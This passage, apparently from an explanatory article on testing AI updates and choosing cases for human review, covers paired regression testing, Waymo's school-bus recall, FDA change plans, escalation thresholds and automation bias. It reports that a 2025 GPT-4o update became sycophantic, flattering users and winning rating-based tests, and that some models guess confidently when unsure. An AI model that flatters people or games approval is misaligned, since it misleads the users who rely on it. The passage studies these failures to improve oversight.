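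*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × (*b* + *c*) / (*b* − *c*)²

Suppose retraining causes new misses in 0.05% of typed letters and corrects old ones in 0.01%. The net rise is still 0.04 percentage points, but the provider now needs only about 29,000 letters to detect it. It can test on old letters that weren't used in training, so it doesn't have to wait for new ones.

The saving depends on how much the two versions' mistakes overlap. A retrained model usually repeats most of the old model's mistakes, so *b* and *c* are small. If the mistakes were unrelated, *b* and *c* would add up to about 0.44%, and the formula would give 215,000 again.

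Clinicians also have less to read, because they need to check only the letters that the two versions sort differently. If the versions disagree on 1% of the 29,000 letters, clinicians read about 290, at a cost of roughly $7,400. This measures the change in the miss rate but not the rate itself, since nobody reads the urgent letters that both versions marked routine.

Driverless cars are harder to test this way. Engineers can replay a recording of a street to a new version of the software, but if the new version steers or brakes differently, the recording can't show how other drivers would have reacted.

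### Waymo's school-bus recall

In the autumn of 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped for school buses and then drove on while the buses' red lights were still flashing. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars' software had a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the older feature sometimes treated a waiting car as an obstruction to the school bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved out of the way.

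Two parts of the software interacted to cause this regression. The existing priority-vehicle feature had not caused this behaviour before, and the new predictions might have looked good in a test of predictions alone. To find the fault before release, engineers would have needed to run the complete software in a scene where a car waits beside a stopped school bus.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and its monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. The company decided on 30 October to issue a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule, and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The December recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the hotfix. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the defect, but no collisions.

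Austin's school district continued to record violations. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* describes a 20 November memo in which the district's lawyer counted five since Waymo's 5 November letter about the update. Some of those cars may not yet have had the hotfix, which Waymo was still installing until 17 November, but that can't explain the violations after that date. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test, and afterwards recorded two or three more violations. Its total for the school year had reached 24 by mid-January.

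#### What the regulator's query establishes

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The regulator uses such queries to examine whether a recall's remedy was adequate. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, and the agency will look for their causes.

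This shows that Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the update, but not that the hotfix failed to correct the defect described in the recall, because the later incidents may have had other causes. The recall concerned cars that slowed or stopped and then set off too early. But Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for the Austin district, said that some cars had not stopped at all before approaching the bus. In one January incident, the car stopped and requested remote help, and a worker wrongly replied that the bus's signals were not active, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator.

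Waymo needed to test whether its cars still passed stopped school buses, as well as whether it had removed one reason they did so. A car that passes a stopped bus puts a child crossing the road in the same danger whatever the reason.

The fix could have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while NHTSA's earlier investigation stayed open for nearly a year after the hotfix. Suppose Waymo's cars illegally passed ten buses in those two months, and then two a month during seven months of school. Fourteen of the 24 incidents would have come after the fix, even though the rate fell from five a month to two. The comparison would also depend on how many cars were on the road and how many buses they met.

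NHTSA appears to have anticipated this problem. In its December *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus and which software version was running at each incident. With complete answers, NHTSA could compare violations per encounter before and after the update. Outsiders can't make that comparison because NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out.

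In response to the query, Waymo said it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March". If so, its more recent software may well be better, but that wouldn't show that the November 2025 hotfix was enough. Citations also under-count violations. The first event that Waymo traced to the defect led to no citation. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its school buses, but a district without them would probably miss many violations. The period since March also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

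Waymo and the district disagreed partly about what would count as success. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around stopped school buses. That standard is lower than it may sound, since Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. The district wanted a guarantee that Waymo's cars would obey the law. Testing can't prove a failure rate of zero, but a car that meets a stopped bus has a simple legal duty, and comparing it with careless drivers doesn't show that Waymo had fixed the problem. If Waymo and the district had agreed on a maximum rate of violations per encounter, and on what Waymo would do if its cars exceeded it, they could at least have judged the update by the same standard.

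### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As in the Waymo bus case, the fault seems to have come from a combination of changes.

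Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard tests on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new model while others kept the old one, and those who tried the new model seemed to like it. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, and users' approval was a poor substitute because people tend to approve of flattery. OpenAI had also trained the model partly on the same kind of rating it then used to judge the A/B test, so a model that had learned to win approval at the expense of good advice could do well on the test because of that fault.

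Some expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

That decision was easier to defend at the time than it is now. The newsletter Interconnects estimates that OpenAI had something like hundreds of signals to check before a release. If a company ran 100 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a good update would fail at least one of them more than 99% of the time. A company that let every doubt block a release would almost never release anything. It can reduce this problem by deciding in advance which tests can block a release by themselves and how it will follow up on testers' doubts. In OpenAI's case, a few dozen conversations in which a user proposed a bad idea might have settled the question.

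OpenAI handled the reversal much better than the testing. It watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* objects that a sycophancy test won't catch other untested failures, and calls for a broad effort to imagine what might go wrong next. The objection is fair, but a list of imagined failures will also have gaps. The commitment to act on testers' doubts is probably the more useful change,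 because people can notice a problem that no one had thought to measure, but OpenAI would still have to keep to it when A/B results look good and a release is waiting.

### Agreeing changes and tests in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a formal way to settle such matters before a change. Medical device makers generally need new permission from the agency for a significant change, which is awkward for AI they expect to retrain repeatedly. They can instead submit a predetermined change control plan when they first apply to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, they can later make the changes it describes without a new application for each.

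FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. The 2024 version explains these parts in detail. The description must be specific, so a general promise to improve accuracy would not be enough. The test methods must include acceptance criteria, which are the results a new version has to achieve before release. The assessment of effects covers each change's benefits and risks, and how the tests will address those risks. Manufacturers should consider patients of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups throughout, which makes it harder for a good average to hide worse results in one group.

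If the referral tool were a device under FDA rules, its provider could plan to retrain it each year on new samples of handwriting. The plan might require a miss rate of no more than 1.5% on handwritten letters from doctors whose writing the tool had never processed. For typed letters, it might require testing both versions on the same 30,000 letters, with the upper end of the confidence interval for the increase in the miss rate below 0.1 percentage points. With the figures used earlier, the new version would probably pass. The interval would run from about 0.01 to 0.07 points, so the provider would know it was accepting a small regression and roughly how large.

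Under the plan, the provider could not release a version that missed either target. It could keep the old version, try again using the approved methods, or apply to the FDA for permission in the usual way. If it released the failed version anyway, the FDA would generally treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, and could ask a court to stop its sale or have it seized. The guidance is only a set of recommendations, but the penalties for departing from an authorised plan come from the underlying law.

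The hospital would benefit too, because the FDA recommends labelling that tells users the device has such a plan and that updates may change its performance. As the manufacturer makes changes, it should describe them and summarise how well the device now works. Staff who knew an update had slightly raised the miss rate on typed letters could re-read more of those letters for a few months.

These plans work best for changes a manufacturer can foresee. If nobody had known about the handwriting problem when the provider applied, the plan would probably not include a repair for it, and the provider might need a new FDA review before releasing one. The review could catch a regression the provider had overlooked, but patients would remain exposed to the known failure during the review unless the hospital kept handwritten letters away from the tool. The acceptance criteria can also omit something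 important. Even if OpenAI had written its April tests into a plan months earlier, the sycophantic model would still have passed them.

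## Deciding which cases go to a human reviewer

The hospital needs a rule for choosing which letters a clinician reads, both while the provider tests a retrained referral tool and afterwards, for any errors that remain. The simplest rule is to send a clinician every letter with a feature known to cause errors, such as handwriting. A clerk can apply this rule without any information from the tool, so it works even when the tool gives a wrong answer with high confidence. A manager can also check later whether staff followed it.

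However, the rule treats all handwritten letters alike. Urgent cases are missed in 4% of them, so clinicians read 24 other letters for each one with a missed urgent case. The rule also does nothing about typed letters, which account for almost half of the misses.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose the tool has a probability *p* of missing an urgent case in a particular letter. Each miss causes harm *H*, a review costs *r*, and clinicians correct a share *c* of the misses they see. If the tool decides alone, the expected harm is *pH*. If a clinician reads the letter, the hospital pays *r* and still expects harm of *p*(1 − *c*)*H*. Review is the cheaper option when

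*r* + *p*(1 − *c*)*H* < *pH*

which simplifies to

*p* > *r* / (*cH*)

If a review costs $25, an AI error causes $5,000 of harm, and reviewers catch 80% of errors, a letter is worth reviewing when the chance of an error is above 25/(5,000 × 0.8), or 0.625%. Handwritten letters have a 4% error rate, so they should go to a clinician, whose review prevents an average of $160 of harm per letter. Reviewing typed letters, which have a 0.2% error rate, prevents an average of only $8 per letter, so they should not be sent.

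According to *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the best rule for declining to answer comes from C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. Chow's version has no catch rate because it gives every declined case the same penalty, whatever happens to the case next.

If clinicians catch only 40% of errors, the threshold doubles to 1.25%. Handwritten letters have a miss rate of 1% after retraining, so reviewing them is worthwhile at the higher catch rate but not at the lower one. The threshold also depends on how much a miss would harm the patient. If a missed cancer cost $50,000, the threshold for letters about suspected cancer would be 0.0625%, and it would be worth having clinicians read even the typed ones.

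The formula leaves out mistakes that reviewers introduce. If clinicians turned one correct decision in every 1,000 into a miss, each review would cause about $5 of harm, and the threshold would rise to about 0.75%.

### Coverage and the errors that remain

Some typed letters may be worth reading even if the average one is not. Suppose the tool gives each letter a confidence score, and the 5% of typed letters with the lowest scores contain 40% of the misses. That is 76 misses in 4,750 letters, or 1.6%, which is well above the threshold.

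Coverage is the share of cases the system decides without a reviewer. As the hospital escalates more letters, coverage falls. If the score is informative, the miss rate among the letters the tool still decides falls too.

| Letters that clinicians read | Coverage | Miss rate where the tool decides | All misses left a year | Harm and review costs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.39% | 390 | $1.95 million |
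| Recognised handwritten letters | 95.5% | 0.22% | 246 | $1.34 million |
| Those and 4,750 doubtful typed letters | 90.8% | 0.15% | 185 | $1.16 million |
| All | 0% | None decided | 78 | $2.89 million |

A provider can get a very low miss rate in the third column by letting the tool decide only the easiest letters, so that rate means little unless the provider also reports coverage. The rate also leaves out the errors that clinicians overlook, and 78 misses would remain even if clinicians read every letter.

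### Turning a score into a probability

The hospital can rank letters by any score, as long as wrong decisions tend to score lower than right ones. To apply the 0.625% threshold directly, it needs the probability that each decision is wrong. A tool is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is wrong. For example, it should be wrong on about 2% of the letters to which it gives a 2% chance of error. The hospital can check this by grouping letters by their stated probability and comparing the tool's decisions in each group with clinicians' decisions.

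The check is slow when errors are rare. If clinicians found six misses in a group of 1,000 letters, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 0.3% to 1.3%, so the hospital still wouldn't know whether that group was above or below the threshold.

When a tool is overconfident, a developer can often correct its probabilities without retraining it. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the raw scores by a constant before the softmax step. The developer chooses the constant that makes the probabilities best fit a set of cases kept out of training. The plant app described earlier had raw scores of 6, 2 and 1 and gave the first plant a probability of 97.6%. Dividing the scores by 2 lowers this to 82.1% without changing the app's answer.

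But the model's confidence for the dog, with raw scores of 1, −3 and −4, also falls from 97.6% to 82.1%. Temperature scaling can correct overconfidence on average, but here it doesn't help separate the dog from the plants.

Calibration doesn't make a score useful for choosing which letters to escalate either. A tool that gave every letter a 0.39% chance of a miss would be perfectly calibrated for the hospital's current post, but reviewers couldn't use it to choose between letters because they would all have the same score.

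### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does not depend on the model's probabilities being correct. The hospital takes 999 letters that the developers did not use in training, along with clinicians' answers for each. For each letter, it calculates a score, such as 1 minus the probability that the tool gave to the right answer. It sorts the scores from smallest to largest and notes the 990th, say 0.7.

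For a new letter, the hospital keeps every answer with a score of 0.7 or less, which means every answer the tool gives a probability of at least 30%. If the tool gives "routine" 80% and "urgent" 20%, only "routine" remains, and the tool can act. If it gives them 60% and 40%, both remain, and the letter goes to a clinician.

If the new letter is like the old ones, the answers kept will include the right one at least 99% of the time. This is because the new letter's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order, and in 990 of those it is no higher than the cut-off. In general, with *n* letters and a tolerated failure rate of α, the cut-off is the score in place (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee holds for a poor model too, but more letters will then go to clinicians. Chatrath and colleagues cite versions of this method for language models, including models whose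 internal probabilities users cannot see.

The argument assumes that the old and new letters are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would make no statistical difference. A new scanner or a new group of doctors could break that assumption.

The guarantee also holds only on average across all letters. The method could fail on 10% of handwritten letters and 0.5% of typed ones and still meet the 99% target, because only 5% of letters are handwritten. To protect patients whose letters are handwritten, the hospital would have to set a separate cut-off using those letters alone.

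The guarantee also doesn't limit the error rate to 1% among letters that the tool decides by itself. If the tool kept both answers for half of all letters, none of those could count as a failure, so it could be wrong on 2% of the rest. The hospital could get closer to what it needs by setting the cut-off using only urgent letters. This would limit the share of urgent letters that the tool marks routine by itself.

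### Inputs unlike the training data

Confidence scores are often least reliable on unfamiliar cases, which are among those that most need a reviewer. The score comes from the same computation as the answer, so a tool that misreads "severe" as "several" may still give its decision a high score. Developers also tune the scores on familiar cases.

An out-of-distribution detector measures how unusual an input is. One method uses the overall size of the raw scores, which softmax discards. For the plant, this size is the logarithm of *e*⁶ + *e*² + *e*¹, or about 6.0. For the dog, whose raw scores are 1, −3 and −4, it is about 1.0. The app could send any photograph that scores below, say, 3 to a person.

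Another method uses the list of numbers, *h*, with which the model represents an input internally. It measures how far *h* is from the average for the training examples, μ:

*d*² = (*h* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ)

Here Σ describes how much each number varies across the training examples and how the numbers vary together. A small departure has a large effect if the training examples vary little in that respect.

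Either method needs a cut-off. If the hospital set it so that 1% of ordinary letters exceeded it, clinicians would read about 1,000 extra letters a year at a cost of $25,000. By the threshold rule, this is worthwhile if the tool has missed something in more than about six of them. Unusual letters aren't necessarily difficult, though. The tool might handle a letter on coloured paper well but miss a stroke described in vague terms in an ordinary-looking typed letter. Also, developers can test a detector only on the kinds of unusual input they have thought of.

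#### How often language models guess

A language model could escalate a question by admitting that it doesn't know the answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of this in *AA-Omniscience*, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. They work at Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The firm's current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals.

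In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version of the test. At its highest effort setting, Astra gave wrong answers to 51% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly and declined the rest. If an organisation escalated only the questions that Astra declined, no reviewer would see those wrong answers. On the current version, the rate of wrong answers is only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort.

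Models that answer more questions correctly do not necessarily guess less often when they are unsure. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, but three other models have the lowest hallucination rates. One of them, LFM3-1.7B, is a small model with a rate of 8%. The rate can also change a lot between releases. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, down from 92%. An organisation that relies on a model to flag its uncertain answers should retest how reliably it does so after every upgrade.

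Ordinary scoring encourages guessing. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses none, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while declining to answer earns none. Artificial Analysis' net score subtracts a point for a wrong answer, so the same guess loses 0.6 points on average, and answering is better than declining only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

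These questions test factual recall, so the rates do not show how often the same models would guess about a referral letter they were given.

### Comparing the reviewer with the machine

A letter that is hard for the tool may be equally hard for a clinician. If a letter is so smudged that each would miss an urgent case 10% of the time, the threshold rule still sends it to a clinician, because the rule uses the average catch rate. The hospital then pays $25 for a review that is no more likely to catch an urgent case than the tool.

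Learning-to-defer methods train a system to compare its own accuracy on each case with the reviewer's. According to *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the best possible system defers a case when the expert's chance of being right on it exceeds the machine's by at least the cost of deferring. For the hospital, the clinician's chance of a miss would have to be at least 0.5 percentage points lower than the tool's, since 0.5% of $5,000 is $25. If clinicians always missed a fifth as many urgent cases as the tool, this rule would give the same 0.625% threshold as before.

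To train such a system, the hospital needs letters with both a clinician's decision and the right answer. These have to include letters that clinicians would not normally see, or the system cannot learn where the tool does better than clinicians.

The system can also choose what information to give the reviewer. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that chooses the combination of expert and information with the lowest expected error plus fees. For example, someone could phone the doctor who wrote the smudged letter. If the call and the review together cost $40 and reduced the chance of a miss from 10% to 1%, they would prevent $450 of harm. A less accurate reviewer can become the best choice if the extra information helps that person enough.

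Adding experts can make these systems less accurate. Liu and colleagues trained an image classifier that could defer to simulated dog experts. Each expert identified five dog species with 85% accuracy and other dogs with 75%, but guessed at random on everything else. As the researchers added experts, both the classifier and the whole system became less accurate, even though the experts as a group knew more.

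The usual training method causes this by treating "send it to expert 3" as one more possible answer, weighted by that expert's accuracy. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 90% and the runner-up 10%, a gap of 80 points. With five experts who are each 80% accurate, the weights add up to 5 instead of 1, and the gap shrinks to 16 points. The smaller gap makes it harder for the classifier to learn which answer is right. Liu and colleagues address this by counting only one expert for each training example, the one the system rates highest among those who got it right.

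A system may also send too many cases to one expert. Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*, point out that when one expert is the best choice for most cases, training can lead a system to overlook specialists who are better on a few. For example, a hospital's system might overlook a paediatrician who is the best reader for only 2% of letters. The experts in their study were AI models with fixed abilities, whereas a clinician's accuracy can change with workload.

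### READY: similar accuracy, different amounts of review

Two systems that make the same number of errors can need different amounts of human review if one gives better signs of which answers are wrong. Chatrath and colleagues, most of whom work at the data company Scale AI, measured this in September 2026 with a method called READY.

In one study, 16 AI agent systems audited the same 750 clinical cases. In one type of case, each system had to search a patient's record and decide whether acute kidney injury had developed within 48 hours of a CT scan. It could answer yes or no, or report that the data were missing or that the case was medically ambiguous. It also had to state its confidence as a percentage.

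The researchers used half the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system, below which a person would review the answer. They then fixed the threshold and tested it on the other 375 cases. The reliability of the system and its reviewers together is

*R* = *va* + (1 − *v*)*h*

where *v* is coverage, *a* is the share of unreviewed answers that are right, and *h* is the share of escalated cases that reviewers get right. To meet a target of 76%, a system needed more than an estimate above 76%. The lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval had to reach 76% as well.

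A threshold that barely meets its target on the cases used to choose it will often fail on new ones, so the researchers aimed for 81% on the first half. Across a range of targets, 95% of the thresholds chosen with this margin passed, compared with 46% of those chosen without it.

Without review, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To meet the 76% target, humans had to review 147 of the test cases (39.2%) for GPT-5.4 and 111 (29.6%) for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its errors. If we pick one of its right answers and one of its wrong answers at random, the right one has the higher confidence about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 and 50% by chance. Across all 16 systems, how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones had almost no relationship with accuracy.

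The size of the gap is less certain than the percentages suggest. Systems tend to output the same few confidence values repeatedly, so a small change in the threshold can change whether many cases go to review. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was a better guide to whether its answers were correct, but 61.9% of Qwen's cases needed review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's. This was because the nearest threshold available for Qwen sent far more cases to review than the target required. Gemini-3.1-Pro output only five different values, and no threshold met the target without sending every case to review.

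Confidence was also most inflated where the systems were most often wrong. The figures here combine all the systems' answers.

| Verdict | Share that were right | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 85.6% | 89.4% |
| No | 65.7% | 89.1% |
| Data missing | 54.4% | 83.9% |
| Medically ambiguous | 33.6% | 79.7% |

#### What READY assumes about reviewers

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of the escalated cases right, regardless of how many there were or how difficult they were. They did not measure reviewers' actual performance. A reviewer who corrected 80% of errors and left every right answer alone would reach 90% if half the escalated answers were wrong. But a better escalation rule sends reviewers harder cases, so their success rate might fall as the rule improves.

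If reviewers got only 80% right, Sonnet 5 would need 41.6% of its cases reviewed and GPT-5.4 would need 68.8%. The researchers also calculated that, for the original thresholds to pass, reviewers must be about 68% accurate for Sonnet 5 and 81% for GPT-5.4, so Sonnet 5's result is much less sensitive to the assumed reviewer accuracy. A hospital could check that its own reviewers meet the minimum before relying on the threshold.

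The results also depend on what counts as success. In 21.9% of the audits, the system made a serious mistake in how it investigated the case, sometimes while reaching the right verdict. Counting these audits as failures raised the average share of cases needing review, across all systems and targets, from 53.0% to 69.8%.

### Choosing when there are too few reviewers

The threshold rule works only if clinicians have time to read every letter above the threshold. If they don't, the hospital should rank the letters by *pcH*/*r*, the harm a review prevents divided by its cost, and start with the highest. A letter with a 4% chance of a miss can rank above one with a 10% chance. If clinicians would catch 80% of misses in letters like the first and 20% in letters like the second, reading the first prevents $160 of harm and reading the second prevents $100.

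In September 2026, Park, Kim and colleagues tested this idea in *Risk Is Not Review Value*. They created 720 answers to questions about financial documents and scientific claims, and gave half of them one of five types of error. They compared two ways of choosing the 144 answers (20%) that a reviewer would read. One ranked answers by the estimated risk of error. The other ranked them by that risk multiplied by how correctable and how harmful the likely type of error was.

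Both rankings found about the same number of wrong answers, 142 and 144 on average. But about 102 of those found by the second ranking were correctable, compared with 43 of those found by ranking on risk alone. The second ranking left 72% of all wrong answers uncorrected, compared with 88% for risk alone.

For the benchmark, Park and colleagues assumed how correctable each type of error is. They gave a wrong number a weight of 1, because the reviewer can copy the right number from the source, and an overstated claim a weight of 0.09. No human reviewers tried to correct the answers. A fixed rule determined which corrections would succeed. Like the weights, this rule depended largely on the type of error, which gave the second ranking some built-in advantage. That advantage also depends on the values chosen for the weights, and it disappeared when the researchers raised the two judgements behind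 each weight by 0.2.

Ranking by correctability has a drawback even if the weights are accurate. The second ranking left more of the severe errors unread, and in the run for which Park and colleagues published a breakdown, it selected none of the 60 overstated claims. Their main measure counts only corrected answers, although an organisation can also withhold an answer. If nobody can read a letter, the hospital could put it in the urgent queue until someone has phoned the doctor who wrote it.

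## Whether reviewers catch the errors sent to them

The hospital's plan for handwritten letters assumes that clinicians correct 80% of the misses they see. This rate depends partly on whether they see the letter itself, because a summary written by the tool could repeat its misreading. They also need time to read the letter and enough skill to recognise a dangerous symptom in vague wording.

A reviewer who finds an error must also be able to overrule the system. Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a driverless car might reject everything its remote assistants recommend.

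The system's output also has to be reasonably easy to check. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to a system more often when its output is harder to verify. Showing them the system's reasons does not reliably help, and sometimes makes them trust wrong advice more.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. Researchers first described it in aviation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people may act on a system's wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. Overlooking a problem is the greater danger for the hospital, because the tool's most harmful error is marking an urgent letter as routine.

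*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20%. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their share still fell from 82% to 46%.

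People trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the difference on the other three was about 28 points.

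Time pressure may affect the size of reviewers' errors more than their frequency. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, and the result mattered most if it crossed a 25% threshold. Wrong AI advice turned a correct judgement into an incorrect one in 38 of 560 estimates, or about 7%. The 560 include cases with good advice, so the rate among cases with bad advice was higher. The overall rate was about the same under time pressure, but the affected estimates seemed to be further from the truth.

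#### When the AI declines to answer

An organisation might try to avoid automation bias by hiding the AI's answer whenever it is doubtful. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians and written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these, or none. The clinicians chose which conditions to treat.

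The clinicians handled three cases without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the researchers hid every wrong prediction and a few right ones, and showed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The figures below cover the conditions for which the AI's prediction was wrong or hidden.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
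| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians withheld | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatment, but clinicians still withheld needed treatment more often than they did without AI. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, although all of them had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Withholding of needed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. Experience may not explain the difference, because the experienced group also included more physicians and fewer nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

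Estimates of how much escalation helps usually assume that reviewers will judge an escalated case as if no AI were involved, but the clinicians in this study did not. If the hospital labelled letters "the tool could not sort this", clinicians might miss more of the urgent ones than if the letters had arrived as ordinary post.

### Errors that are hard for people too

Reviewers also miss errors for reasons that have little to do with trust in the model. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of PulmoFoundation, an AI model that helps diagnose lung disease from tissue samples. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. In 93 of the 120, the person reading the sample gave the same wrong answer, so readers caught at most 22.5% of the model's errors. But in 81 of those 93, the reader had also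 got the case wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the reader had changed from a right answer to the model's wrong one.

The model was still worth using, because readers corrected 477 diagnoses with its help and did worse in only 32 readings. They were poor at catching its errors mainly because the same samples were hard for them too. Warning them about automation bias would not have helped with the 81, but a more specialised reader or a further test might have.

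If the hospital's clinicians also caught only 22.5% of errors, a letter would be worth reviewing only when the chance of a miss exceeded 2.2%, instead of 0.625%. Handwritten letters would be worth reviewing at their present miss rate of 4%, but not after retraining had cut it to 1%.

Some errors are much easier to catch. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a trial in which general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a language model. When cardiologists oversaw the model, they identified most of the hallucinations. In one case, AMIE reported a feature of a heart scan that was not in the record, which a cardiologist could check. However, the 6.5% counts only hallucinations that the cardiologists reported, so it may omit some that they overlooked.

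Errors are also rarer in the hospital's letters than in the experiments. The mammogram experiment planted errors in 30% of the later cases, and the trial in Pakistan planted them in half the cases of one group. Of the handwritten letters the hospital's clinicians read, 1 in 25 has a missed urgent case, and after retraining it would be 1 in 100. A clinician who read 20 letters a day would then see about one error a week, and might start to skim. But doctors in an experiment may also take less care, because they have no real patient to worry about, so it isn't clear whether these experiments make reviewers look better or worse than they are at work.

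### Breast screening in Sweden

A well-designed combination of people and AI can do better than people alone. In ordinary Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI model scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The model also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for almost 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5% for both. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI.

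The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. This 12% fall could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from a fall of 35% to a rise of 18%. But the researchers had set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by 20% or more, and the interval excludes a rise that large.

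At least one radiologist looked at every mammogram, which probably explains much of the success. If the AI gave a woman a wrongly low risk score, one radiologist, rather than two, still checked her mammogram. The hospital's tool, by contrast, marks typed letters routine without anyone reading them. MASAI compared two whole screening procedures, so its results don't show how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes.

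### A wrong answer in Austin

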